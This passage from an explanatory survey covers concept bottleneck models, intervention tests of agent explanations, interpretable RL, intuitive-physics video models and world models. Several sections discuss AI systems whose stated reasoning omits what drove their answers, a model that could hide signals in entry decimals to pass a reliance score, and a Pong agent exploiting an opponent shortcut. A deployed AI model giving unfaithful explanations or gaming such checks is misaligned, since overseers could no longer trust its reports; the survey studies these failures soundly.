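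Mahinpei and colleagues also tried some remedies. They added an unlabelled entry to hold the missing concept, but the model didn't reliably store it there. They tried a method that removes correlations between entries, but they could still predict every concept from every entry, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other. For instance, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x².

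Rounding each entry to "yes" or "no" removes the decimals that carry the extra signal. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with rounded entries leak little but start out much less accurate, and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. Rounding may still leave extra information in the state, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no entries can together describe an image quite well.

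More recent methods penalise extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary concept model can increase its error, and proposes a "minimal" version that responds better to corrections. Models trained with the penalties in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

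A low leakage score can be misleading, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, one of which scored 0.0017, while the ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523. The low-scoring design predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept entries did not need to carry extra information, but they also did not explain the answer.

### A defence of leakage

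*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A list of concepts is almost never complete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. The paper proposes adding a training term that measures the error in the model's answer when true values replace all the estimated concepts. This teaches the model to respond to corrections while still using other information to fill the gaps.

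With 22 of the bird concepts and 500 unlabelled entries, a model trained this way identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. It estimated the concepts about as accurately as the non-leaking model and responded well to corrections. For each species, the researcher listed the five entries with the largest weights. The two models' lists shared 4.3 entries on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the non-leaking model. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0, and some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

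The paper makes a good case that leakage doesn't always prevent correction, but it is less convincing about explanation. Five large weights can match while 500 small ones decide the close cases, and most of the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information outside the labelled concepts. That may be fine for someone who wants the right species, but someone who needs to know why a car didn't brake has more reason to worry about what the 500 entries contain.

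### When perception is wrong

A model that sends everything through clean entries can still give a false account of its decisions if the entries are wrong. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) found that the parts of the image that affected each concept did not correspond to the concept's meaning. So a model may report a bird's wing colour without getting it from the wing.

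Concept labels can encourage a network to give explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decision. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, so a bird photographed from behind may be labelled "striped breast". A network can learn to report those stripes only by inferring them from something else, such as the bird's back. If it then gives the striped breast as its reason for classifying the bird as a Savannah sparrow, the explanation may be backwards, since the network probably had to recognise the kind of bird before it could report the stripes.

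Changing the background exposes some of these errors. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new scenes so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. The concept models got about 7% of the concepts wrong, or eight per bird, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs. They misidentified 48% of the birds, fewer than the ordinary network's 63%.

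An explanation of an agent's decision can be faithful even if the agent acted on a wrong entry in its state. Suppose a car brakes because the gap recorded in its state is 30 m, when the real gap is 60 m. It is still true that the car braked because it estimated a gap of 30 m. But if the entry actually tracks how dark the road looks, an explanation based on the entry's label gives the wrong reason as well as the wrong distance.

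### Changing one entry and predicting the action

An engineer can test a stated explanation by intervening on the agent:

1. Record a situation, the readable entries and the action the agent takes.
2. Write the stated reasoning as a rule that is precise enough to predict actions.
3. Change one readable entry and leave everything else alone, including the image and any unlabelled branch.
4. Use the rule to predict the new action before running the agent.
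5. Run the rest of the agent from the changed state and compare its action with the prediction.
6. Repeat this in many situations, with some changes that should alter the action and some that shouldn't.

Take an invented car that always travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. Its stated rule is to brake if the gap is under 40 m. Inside, it calculates

S = (40 − gap entry) + 3 × (40 − b)

and brakes if S is positive. Here b is a second estimate of the gap, which an unlabelled branch takes from the image.

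| Situation | Gap entry | b | S | Rule predicts | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry 45 m ahead | 45 | 45 | −20 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| Lorry 35 m ahead | 35 | 35 | 20 | Brake | Brake |
| Lorry 45 m ahead, engineer changes the entry | 35 | 45 | −10 | Brake | Hold speed |

In normal driving the two estimates agree, so the rule predicts every action correctly. It fails only when the engineer makes the estimates differ. Koh and colleagues said they avoided a side branch because it may also estimate the concept that a person is trying to change.

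It also helps to test the model with false concept values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) measures how much correct concepts improve a model's performance and how much incorrect ones reduce it, because a model that bypasses its concepts should respond only weakly to both.

A prediction can fail even when the explanation is faithful. The change may have created a state that never occurs, such as a stationary car whose position keeps changing, and a network can behave oddly in a state that wasn't in its training data. The engineer should therefore choose combinations of values that occur in real driving. Even then, the test doesn't check perception, because it starts after the entries have their values. To check perception, the engineer can move the lorry in a simulator and see whether the gap entry changes by the right amount, then change only the lighting and see whether the entry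 stays the same.

### Removing the unlabelled branch

The intervention test shows whether the readable entries affect the agent's decisions. To measure how much the unlabelled branch affects them, an engineer can replace its output with a constant and see how often the decisions change. If the average gap in the car's recorded drives is 60 m, the engineer sets the branch's output, b, to 60. With a lorry 35 m ahead, S becomes 5 − 60 = −55, so the car doesn't brake, and it wouldn't brake at any other distance either.

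Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turn this into a score. They run a model on a set of test cases twice, first with its branch working normally and then with the branch cut off from the input. The score is the percentage of cases in which the two predictions agree, so 100% means that the branch never changed the answer.

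The score is an estimate. For a score of 60% on 1,000 cases, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their branches, even on a task where the labelled concepts were enough. The car likewise relies on a branch it doesn't need. Its gap entry contains all the necessary information, and if the designer retrained it without the branch, it could learn to brake whenever 40 − gap is positive. The loss after removing a branch therefore measures how much this particular agent relies on it. Finding out whether any agent would need the branch requires training one without it.

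Sometimes a model needs its branch because its readable reasoning is too simple. Suppose a robot should act if exactly one of two switches is on. No weighted sum of the two switches gives the right answer in all four cases, so a model whose readable part can only compute weighted sums needs its branch, even though both switches are readable.

To fix this, Debot and Marra penalise disagreement between the two runs during training. When judging from a photograph whether a celebrity was young, a model trained with the penalty was 84.75% accurate, compared with 84.94% without it. Its largest weights moved from unlabelled numbers to concepts such as grey hair. On other tasks, reducing reliance on the branch lowered accuracy much more.

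The score is reliable only if the labelled entries contain no hidden signals. A model could get a perfect score by encoding its hidden signals in the decimals of those entries instead of in the branch, so an engineer has to test for leakage separately.

### The agent that watched the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play it with readable steps from start to finish. An object extractor lists the positions of the ball and the two paddles. Fixed functions calculate relations between them, such as vertical distance, and a decision tree picks the move. The researchers first trained a small neural network to choose moves and then copied its behaviour into the tree. The agent uses the tree to play,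 so the tree determines its moves once it has the list of objects.

The agent averaged 17.2 points, slightly better than an ordinary deep network's 16.4. But reading the tree showed that it chose moves by comparing the agent's paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball, and their heights had a correlation of 99.6%, so copying the opponent worked almost as well as watching the ball.

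To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score dropped to the level of random play. The deep network's score dropped just as far, although heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced its choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer of those maps would have concluded that the network was playing sensibly.

The readable agent was also easy to repair. The researchers deleted the opponent from its list of objects and trained a version without it. This version scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden.

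Here the readable description was faithful and exposed a fault, much as AXIOM's readable object types did when colours changed. To prove the fault, someone still had to find the rule suspicious, work out why it succeeded and design a game in which it would fail.

The agent's object extractor also read positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, an advantage a robot wouldn't have. When the researchers added position errors and hid 5% of the objects, agents learned about as well in eight of nine games, but these used neural networks instead of trees. The trees also depended on relations that people had supplied, and did worse in six of the nine games without them.

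### Whether people can use the descriptions

A faithful description can still be useless to its reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a user study in which people tried to predict an agent's actions from different descriptions of its policy. Overall, they predicted more actions correctly from a decision tree than from text, but they preferred the text. People with little experience of computing did better with a simplified text than with the tree.

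Studies with people are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring the time and memory a computer needs to run a policy, as a substitute for how hard the policy is for a person to work through. These measurements can rank policies by size, but they can't show whether a reader understands what the entries mean. *ReShap* (2026) asks people to work out by hand which action an Atari agent will take and to rate how much they trust it. Only the first task checks their understanding, since people can trust an agent they have misunderstood.

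*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether people can correct a model, with 705 people across two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, with the help of concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, two of which the model always got wrong.

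| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, and people can change the concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts along with the model's answer helped little more than showing the answer alone, and the differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. The concepts mattered more when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time.

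About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the sparrow study, the people who changed them got 86% right, significantly more than people who saw only the answer, but they may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the inactive people made no such difference in the email study. However, motivation may help more when the evidence is visible in a photograph than when people must judge whether an email sounds urgent, which is a matter of opinion.

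People changed a sparrow concept 33% of the time when the model had it wrong and 5% of the time when it was right. They were good at choosing what to change but left two thirds of the errors in place. A person supervising a robot would probably do worse, because they would have less time and no guarantee that the entries affect the robot's decisions.

There is less evidence about agents that take a series of actions. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which concept-based explanations helped people improve at two games, but each group had only 15 people, and participants could not change the concepts.

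### Comparison with written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easier to read than a list of concepts or a decision tree, and it can mention things that no designer thought to label. But the model can still use the original question directly when it produces the answer, so the text may leave out part of what determined that answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer by adding a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it when the model switches to the suggested answer. According to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness varies with the model and the task. Models trained to reason do better than others, but even they often leave out something that influenced them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects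 to relying on such tests, because written reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint and may name a hint that didn't influence it.

Intervening is more informative here too. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If an inserted mistake never changes the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the answer, the original wording may have carried an extra signal, like the decimals in a concept entry.

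Predicting how a changed input should affect the agent's answer is harder when the reasoning is written in prose than when it is a decision tree. An engineer can change the height of the ball and follow the tree's branches to the new move before running the agent. In a page of prose, the engineer can redo a step of arithmetic this way, but not a sentence such as "on balance, the left-hand route seems safer", because it doesn't show how much each reason counted.

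## Whether general learning acquires the same knowledge without built-in priors

Building structure into an agent takes skill and time, and Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that it holds AI back in the long run. If he is right, a general learning method with enough data and computation will acquire knowledge of objects, agents and physics by itself, but people might not be able to inspect that knowledge.

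### The bitter lesson and the case for innate structure

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, bases his argument on the history of AI. Most computer chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on large-scale search. Twenty years later, search and self-play made encoded human knowledge irrelevant in Go as well. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

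According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first in these cases, but progress then levels off. Computation keeps getting cheaper, he argues, so a method that can use more of it eventually does better. He adds that the contents of minds are too complex to describe simply, and that designers should not build in concepts such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. The first three correspond to systems on Spelke's list.

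The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for innate structure. In 2018 he pointed out that the designers of AlphaZero, a program famous for teaching itself chess and Go, had built in the rules of each game and a tree-search algorithm. His strongest argument is that every learner has an inductive bias, so designers can only decide whether to choose it deliberately.

Some of Sutton's examples support Marcus's position. Search works so well in chess because the program has the exact rules, which amount to a perfect world model. Sutton also grants that modern vision systems use convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions about space.

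The history also doesn't establish how a particular prior will fare. For networks that predict forces on atoms, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with computation, the reverse of Sutton's pattern. But rotational symmetry holds exactly for every molecule. Sutton's warning applies better to priors that have exceptions, such as the assumption that the world divides into solid objects, which fails for shadows and spilt milk.

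His argument is about performance, and it leaves open whether a designer should accept a weaker agent because people can check it.

### Object permanence from ordinary video

The most direct evidence for Sutton's side in intuitive physics comes from V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that has no built-in concept of objects. An encoder turns a video into latent numbers. During training, the system hides parts of the video, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the latent numbers for the hidden parts. The loss is the absolute difference between these predictions and the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full video.

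Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA with violation of expectation in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The model receives some frames and predicts the latent numbers for the frames that follow. Its surprise is the distance between this prediction and the numbers the encoder computes from the actual frames. As in ADEPT's tests, the researchers scored matched pairs of videos, so guessing would score 50%.

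V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

The researchers then trained a smaller version of V-JEPA five times on instructional videos and compared it with twenty untrained networks. This comparison matters because some benchmarks have flaws that let even an untrained network score above 50%.

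| Principle | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects move continuously | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Objects obey gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Moving objects have inertia | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain over the untrained networks on solidity and collisions. Solidity is one of Spelke's four principles of objects, and the collision test is the closest of these tests to another of the four, contact. The model therefore acquired much of the core knowledge about single objects, but showed little sign of the core knowledge about how two objects interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that this may be because such interactions are rare in the training videos, because the model receives too few frames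 per second, or because an agent has to handle objects to learn how they interact.

They also report that 128 hours of video were enough for accuracy above 70% on every property they considered. However, they fixed total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. That is far more training than an infant gets in its first weeks. For each property, they reported the score from the best-performing context length, so all these figures are best cases.

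### The same models on harder scenes

Some of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 realistic videos made with a game engine, with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, and swerving is possible only with it, so a model can't pass by learning that one kind of motion looks odd.

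These are the percentages each model got right on the old benchmark and on the main part of the new one:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |

People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2, although they had to judge each video by itself, which is harder than comparing two. The models' scores are also the best of several settings, usually about a dozen, so V-JEPA 2's 57.5% overstates its performance.

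Garrido and colleagues credited V-JEPA's success to predicting in a learned, abstract latent space. The Cosmos result complicates that conclusion, because Cosmos predicts in a space designed for generating images and still scored 85% on the old benchmark.

A model that has learned object permanence could still score low on IntPhys 2 because of limited memory, which Bordes and colleagues name as a likely cause. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. If an object disappeared before that segment began, knowledge of permanence couldn't help the model. For someone who has to rely on the model, though, a failure caused by limited memory is as dangerous as one caused by not having learned permanence.

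Another possibility is that the models learn from the wrong videos. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. The trained model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 3,000 times as much video scored 52%, and two other models scored 53% and 54%.

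Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount or kind of video may not be enough, and propose adding data about the child's own movements. Their results can't show whether the children's videos were better or worse than others, because every model scored too close to chance for a difference to be measured. The recordings also match the infant experiments poorly, because they start when the children were six months old, and infants have already passed several tests of object permanence by that age.

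### What a surprise score responds to

A surprise score is a weak form of inspection because it gives one number for a scene in which many things change. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that existing tests usually add up surprise over large areas of the picture or long stretches of time, so they can't show whether the model responded to the violation or to something else in the scene. When Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame, the curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, and a little noise could decide which had the higher average.

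*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that learns from pixels in three simulated environments. The test either teleported an object to a random place or abruptly changed an object's colour. The colour change is a useful control because it is also sudden and visible but does not break continuity. Surprise was consistently higher for frames with a teleport than for the same frames without one.

Researchers have also used linear probes to examine the models' internal representations. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that, for one version of V-JEPA 2, a probe identified which of four visual appearances a video had with about 98% accuracy, but distinguished possible from impossible events with only about 58% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly, and treats the probe's success and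 the surprise score as separate questions. A model might represent the difference between possible and impossible events without its prediction error reflecting it.

Video generators give similar results. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, both for video generators and for encoders such as V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed images that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the generators must compute whatever the probes detect.

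*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a probe that reached 70.1% accuracy on the easier IntPhys videos. Removing two or three directions from the model's latent space lowered the probe's accuracy almost to chance. This is encouraging for inspection because an engineer would have only a few quantities to watch. But a quantity that separates possible from impossible scenes doesn't identify which object behaved impossibly or where the model predicted it would be. ADEPT's particles recorded both, which let its designers trace one failure to the angle of a screen.

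### Reasoning in generated video

One advantage of a video generator over an encoder is that anyone can watch its output. If it solves a problem by generating a video of the solution, a person might be able to check each step.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tests this idea with tasks organised partly around Spelke's core knowledge. It supplies about a million training clips and a benchmark of 100 tasks, half of them unlike anything in the training set. In one task, a coloured dot must fetch a key from a maze and take it to the door of the same colour. Fixed rules award 30% of the score for moving through the maze, 35% for collecting the key, 25% for reaching the right door and 10% for completing the steps in the right order.

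| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.974 |
| Wan2.2 after training on the suite | 0.760 | 0.610 | 0.685 |
| Sora 2 | 0.569 | 0.523 | 0.546 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.531 | 0.429 | 0.480 |
| Wan2.2 before training | 0.412 | 0.329 | 0.371 |

Training improved Wan2.2 even on tasks that were not in its training data, which supports Sutton's argument. But the improvement stopped early, with the model scoring 0.689 after 200,000 training examples and 0.685 after 500,000. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* attributes the plateau to limits of current video generators and suggests remedies such as explicit state tracking, which is a kind of built-in structure.

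The experiment can't show that more general learning would also fail. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, so a plateau might reflect how few weights were trained. Sutton's argument is also about increasing computation along with data.

The videos are also unreliable as explanations. In one task, the correct procedure is to try candidate pieces in a gap one at a time, cross out those that don't fit and stop at the one that does. Wan2.2 sometimes generated convincing trial and error that did not reflect how it had chosen the piece, which the paper calls "correct answer, wrong method". Treating such a video as a record of the model's reasoning would be the same mistake as trusting unfaithful written reasoning.

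### Core knowledge in language models that see

Language models that accept images learn from far more varied material than video models do. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 230 of these language models on CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about 12 abilities. One task is to say where a ball is after a video shows somebody hiding it under a cup and shuffling the cups.

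Li and colleagues arranged the abilities by the stages of Piaget's theory, from those he placed in infancy to those he placed in adolescence. They found that the models did worse on the early abilities than on the late ones, while people did well throughout. These are some of the scores, in per cent, for people and for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
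| Hidden objects still exist | Early | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Objects persist as wholes | Early | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Telling where one object ends | Early | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Seeing what others see | Middle | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Amounts survive a change of shape | Middle | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Understanding what others want | Late | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Using tools | Late | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Piaget and Spelke disagree about which abilities come first. CoreCognition puts understanding what others want in the last stage, but Spelke counts the representation of agents and their goals among the core systems of infancy. Moving that ability to the early group weakens the pattern, because the models were good at judging intentions but poor at tracking hidden objects and taking another person's viewpoint. They may have learned to judge intentions from the many descriptions of people's motives in their training text.

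Larger models did better, but size helped significantly less with seven of the nine early and middle abilities than with the late ones. Larger models did worse at taking another's viewpoint. This is evidence that scale alone does not supply core knowledge, at least for models built and trained as these were.

A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. Li and colleagues therefore changed the pictures in 45 questions so that each question had the opposite answer, a method they call *concept hacking*. One original picture shows a bridge that seems to narrow with distance, and the right answer is that its width doesn't change. A matching picture could show a bridge that really narrows. A model that has learned "bridges in photographs don't narrow" would get only the first right, and a model that judges width by the lines in the picture would get only the second right. Only a model that understands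 perspective should get both right.

Almost no model was equally accurate on both versions. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered pictures. Larger models were not reliably better. With only 45 pairs, a model's score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test is better for showing a general tendency than for ranking models.

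Describing the relevant concept before asking the question raised average accuracy by more than 6%, which suggests that the models sometimes had knowledge they failed to use.

All 230 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results show what general learning had acquired by then. Newer models do much better on another test inspired by core knowledge.

### What the ARC scores show

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% of ARC-AGI-2, a version of Chollet's ARC puzzle set. In September 2026, OpenAI itself reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

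ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with interactive environments in which the player gets no instructions. When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to a later rescoring. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that presents the environment to the model and carries out its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

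This is the best recent evidence for Sutton's view. Within a year and a half, general-purpose models went from failing almost every puzzle to solving nearly all of them, and nobody had to give them a list of objects or a language of rules first. It was wrong to argue in 2025 that such puzzles couldn't be solved without built-in core knowledge.

The scores are weaker evidence of where the knowledge came from. These models learn from text and pictures made by people, which are full of objects, counting and goals, so they can absorb people's priors from that material. Many ARC puzzles are also public, and a score alone doesn't show how much a model practised on similar puzzles, so it is a poor measure of how efficiently the model learns. The gap of 37 percentage points between the two harnesses suggests that some structure may be outside the network, in software that a designer wrote.

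A correct grid also doesn't show how the model found it. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-2 is about forty times FairlySymbolic's, but its answers come without the readable programs that FairlySymbolic produces. An engineer could ask the model to write such a program and then test it, as WorldCoder did with an earlier language model. However, the model might have originally solved the puzzle in a different way.

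### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent built without an explicit world model may still have had to learn one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect, and the proof includes a way to extract the model without inspecting the network's internals.

The theorem applies to an agent that accepts instructions made of several sub-goals, such as "go to the shelf, then pick up the jar", including instructions that offer a choice of two tasks. It makes these assumptions:

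- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every instruction with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate extracted from the agent's choices. Then for n greater than 1,

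|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

As a simplified example of the extraction, suppose a stiff drawer opens on 70% of pulls. An engineer gives the robot a choice of two goals: pull the drawer 100 times and have it open at most k times, or pull it 100 times and have it open more than k times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot chooses the more likely one, so it picks "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. The engineer tries different values of k and finds that the choice switches at about 70, so the robot's behaviour implies a probability of about 70%.

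If the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on instructions with up to 101 sub-goals, the formula's estimate of the drawer's 70% will be off by at most about 7 percentage points. With up to 10,001 sub-goals, the maximum error falls to 0.7 points.

The theorem guarantees less about rare failures, which are the events safety engineers care most about. If a pull breaks the handle once in 1,000 times, the bound for the first robot is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The robot could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the handle can break.

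Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer instructions. They also proved that the method reveals nothing about an agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action, because such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing the probabilities.

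The theorem partly supports Sutton on acquisition, because an agent that handles a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its environment works, whether or not anybody built in a world model. It also supports his opponents, because the main reason for leaving out a world model disappears if the agent has to learn one anyway. Richens and colleagues take their result as a motive for designing agents with explicit world models.

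The theorem helps with inspection more than most results about general learning do, because it turns an unreadable policy into a table of probabilities. The table for 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 entries. But ten objects that can each be in 100 places have 10²⁰ possible arrangements, so nobody could write out the table for even a small kitchen. A robot with a camera also never sees the full state, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan, so the table describes the environment but may not describe how the agent decides.

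### Accurate prediction without the right law

The theorem is compatible with the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but yielded no consistent law of gravity, because the two results use different standards for a world model. Richens and colleagues require only the probabilities of what happens next, and the transformer did very well at that kind of prediction. Vafa and colleagues tested whether it could apply what it had learned to a new question, the force on each planet.

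A long table of positions and a short law such as Newton's can give the same predictions for every orbit in the training data. But an engineer can use the law to work out how the orbits would change if the star were twice as heavy, a case the table doesn't cover. If the answer turns out wrong, the engineer can also see which term in the law to question.

The same doubt applies to V-JEPA's results. Its surprise scores on simple scenes could come from a general expectation that objects persist, or from many narrower regularities that cover those scenes. Its drop to near 50% on IntPhys 2 fits the second explanation, but it could also occur if the model has the general expectation but a short memory. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester could keep the cluttered scenes and moving cameras but shorten the time each object spends out of sight. If the scores recovered, short memory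 would be the more likely cause. If they stayed near 50%, the model probably never learned a principle that extends beyond simple scenes.
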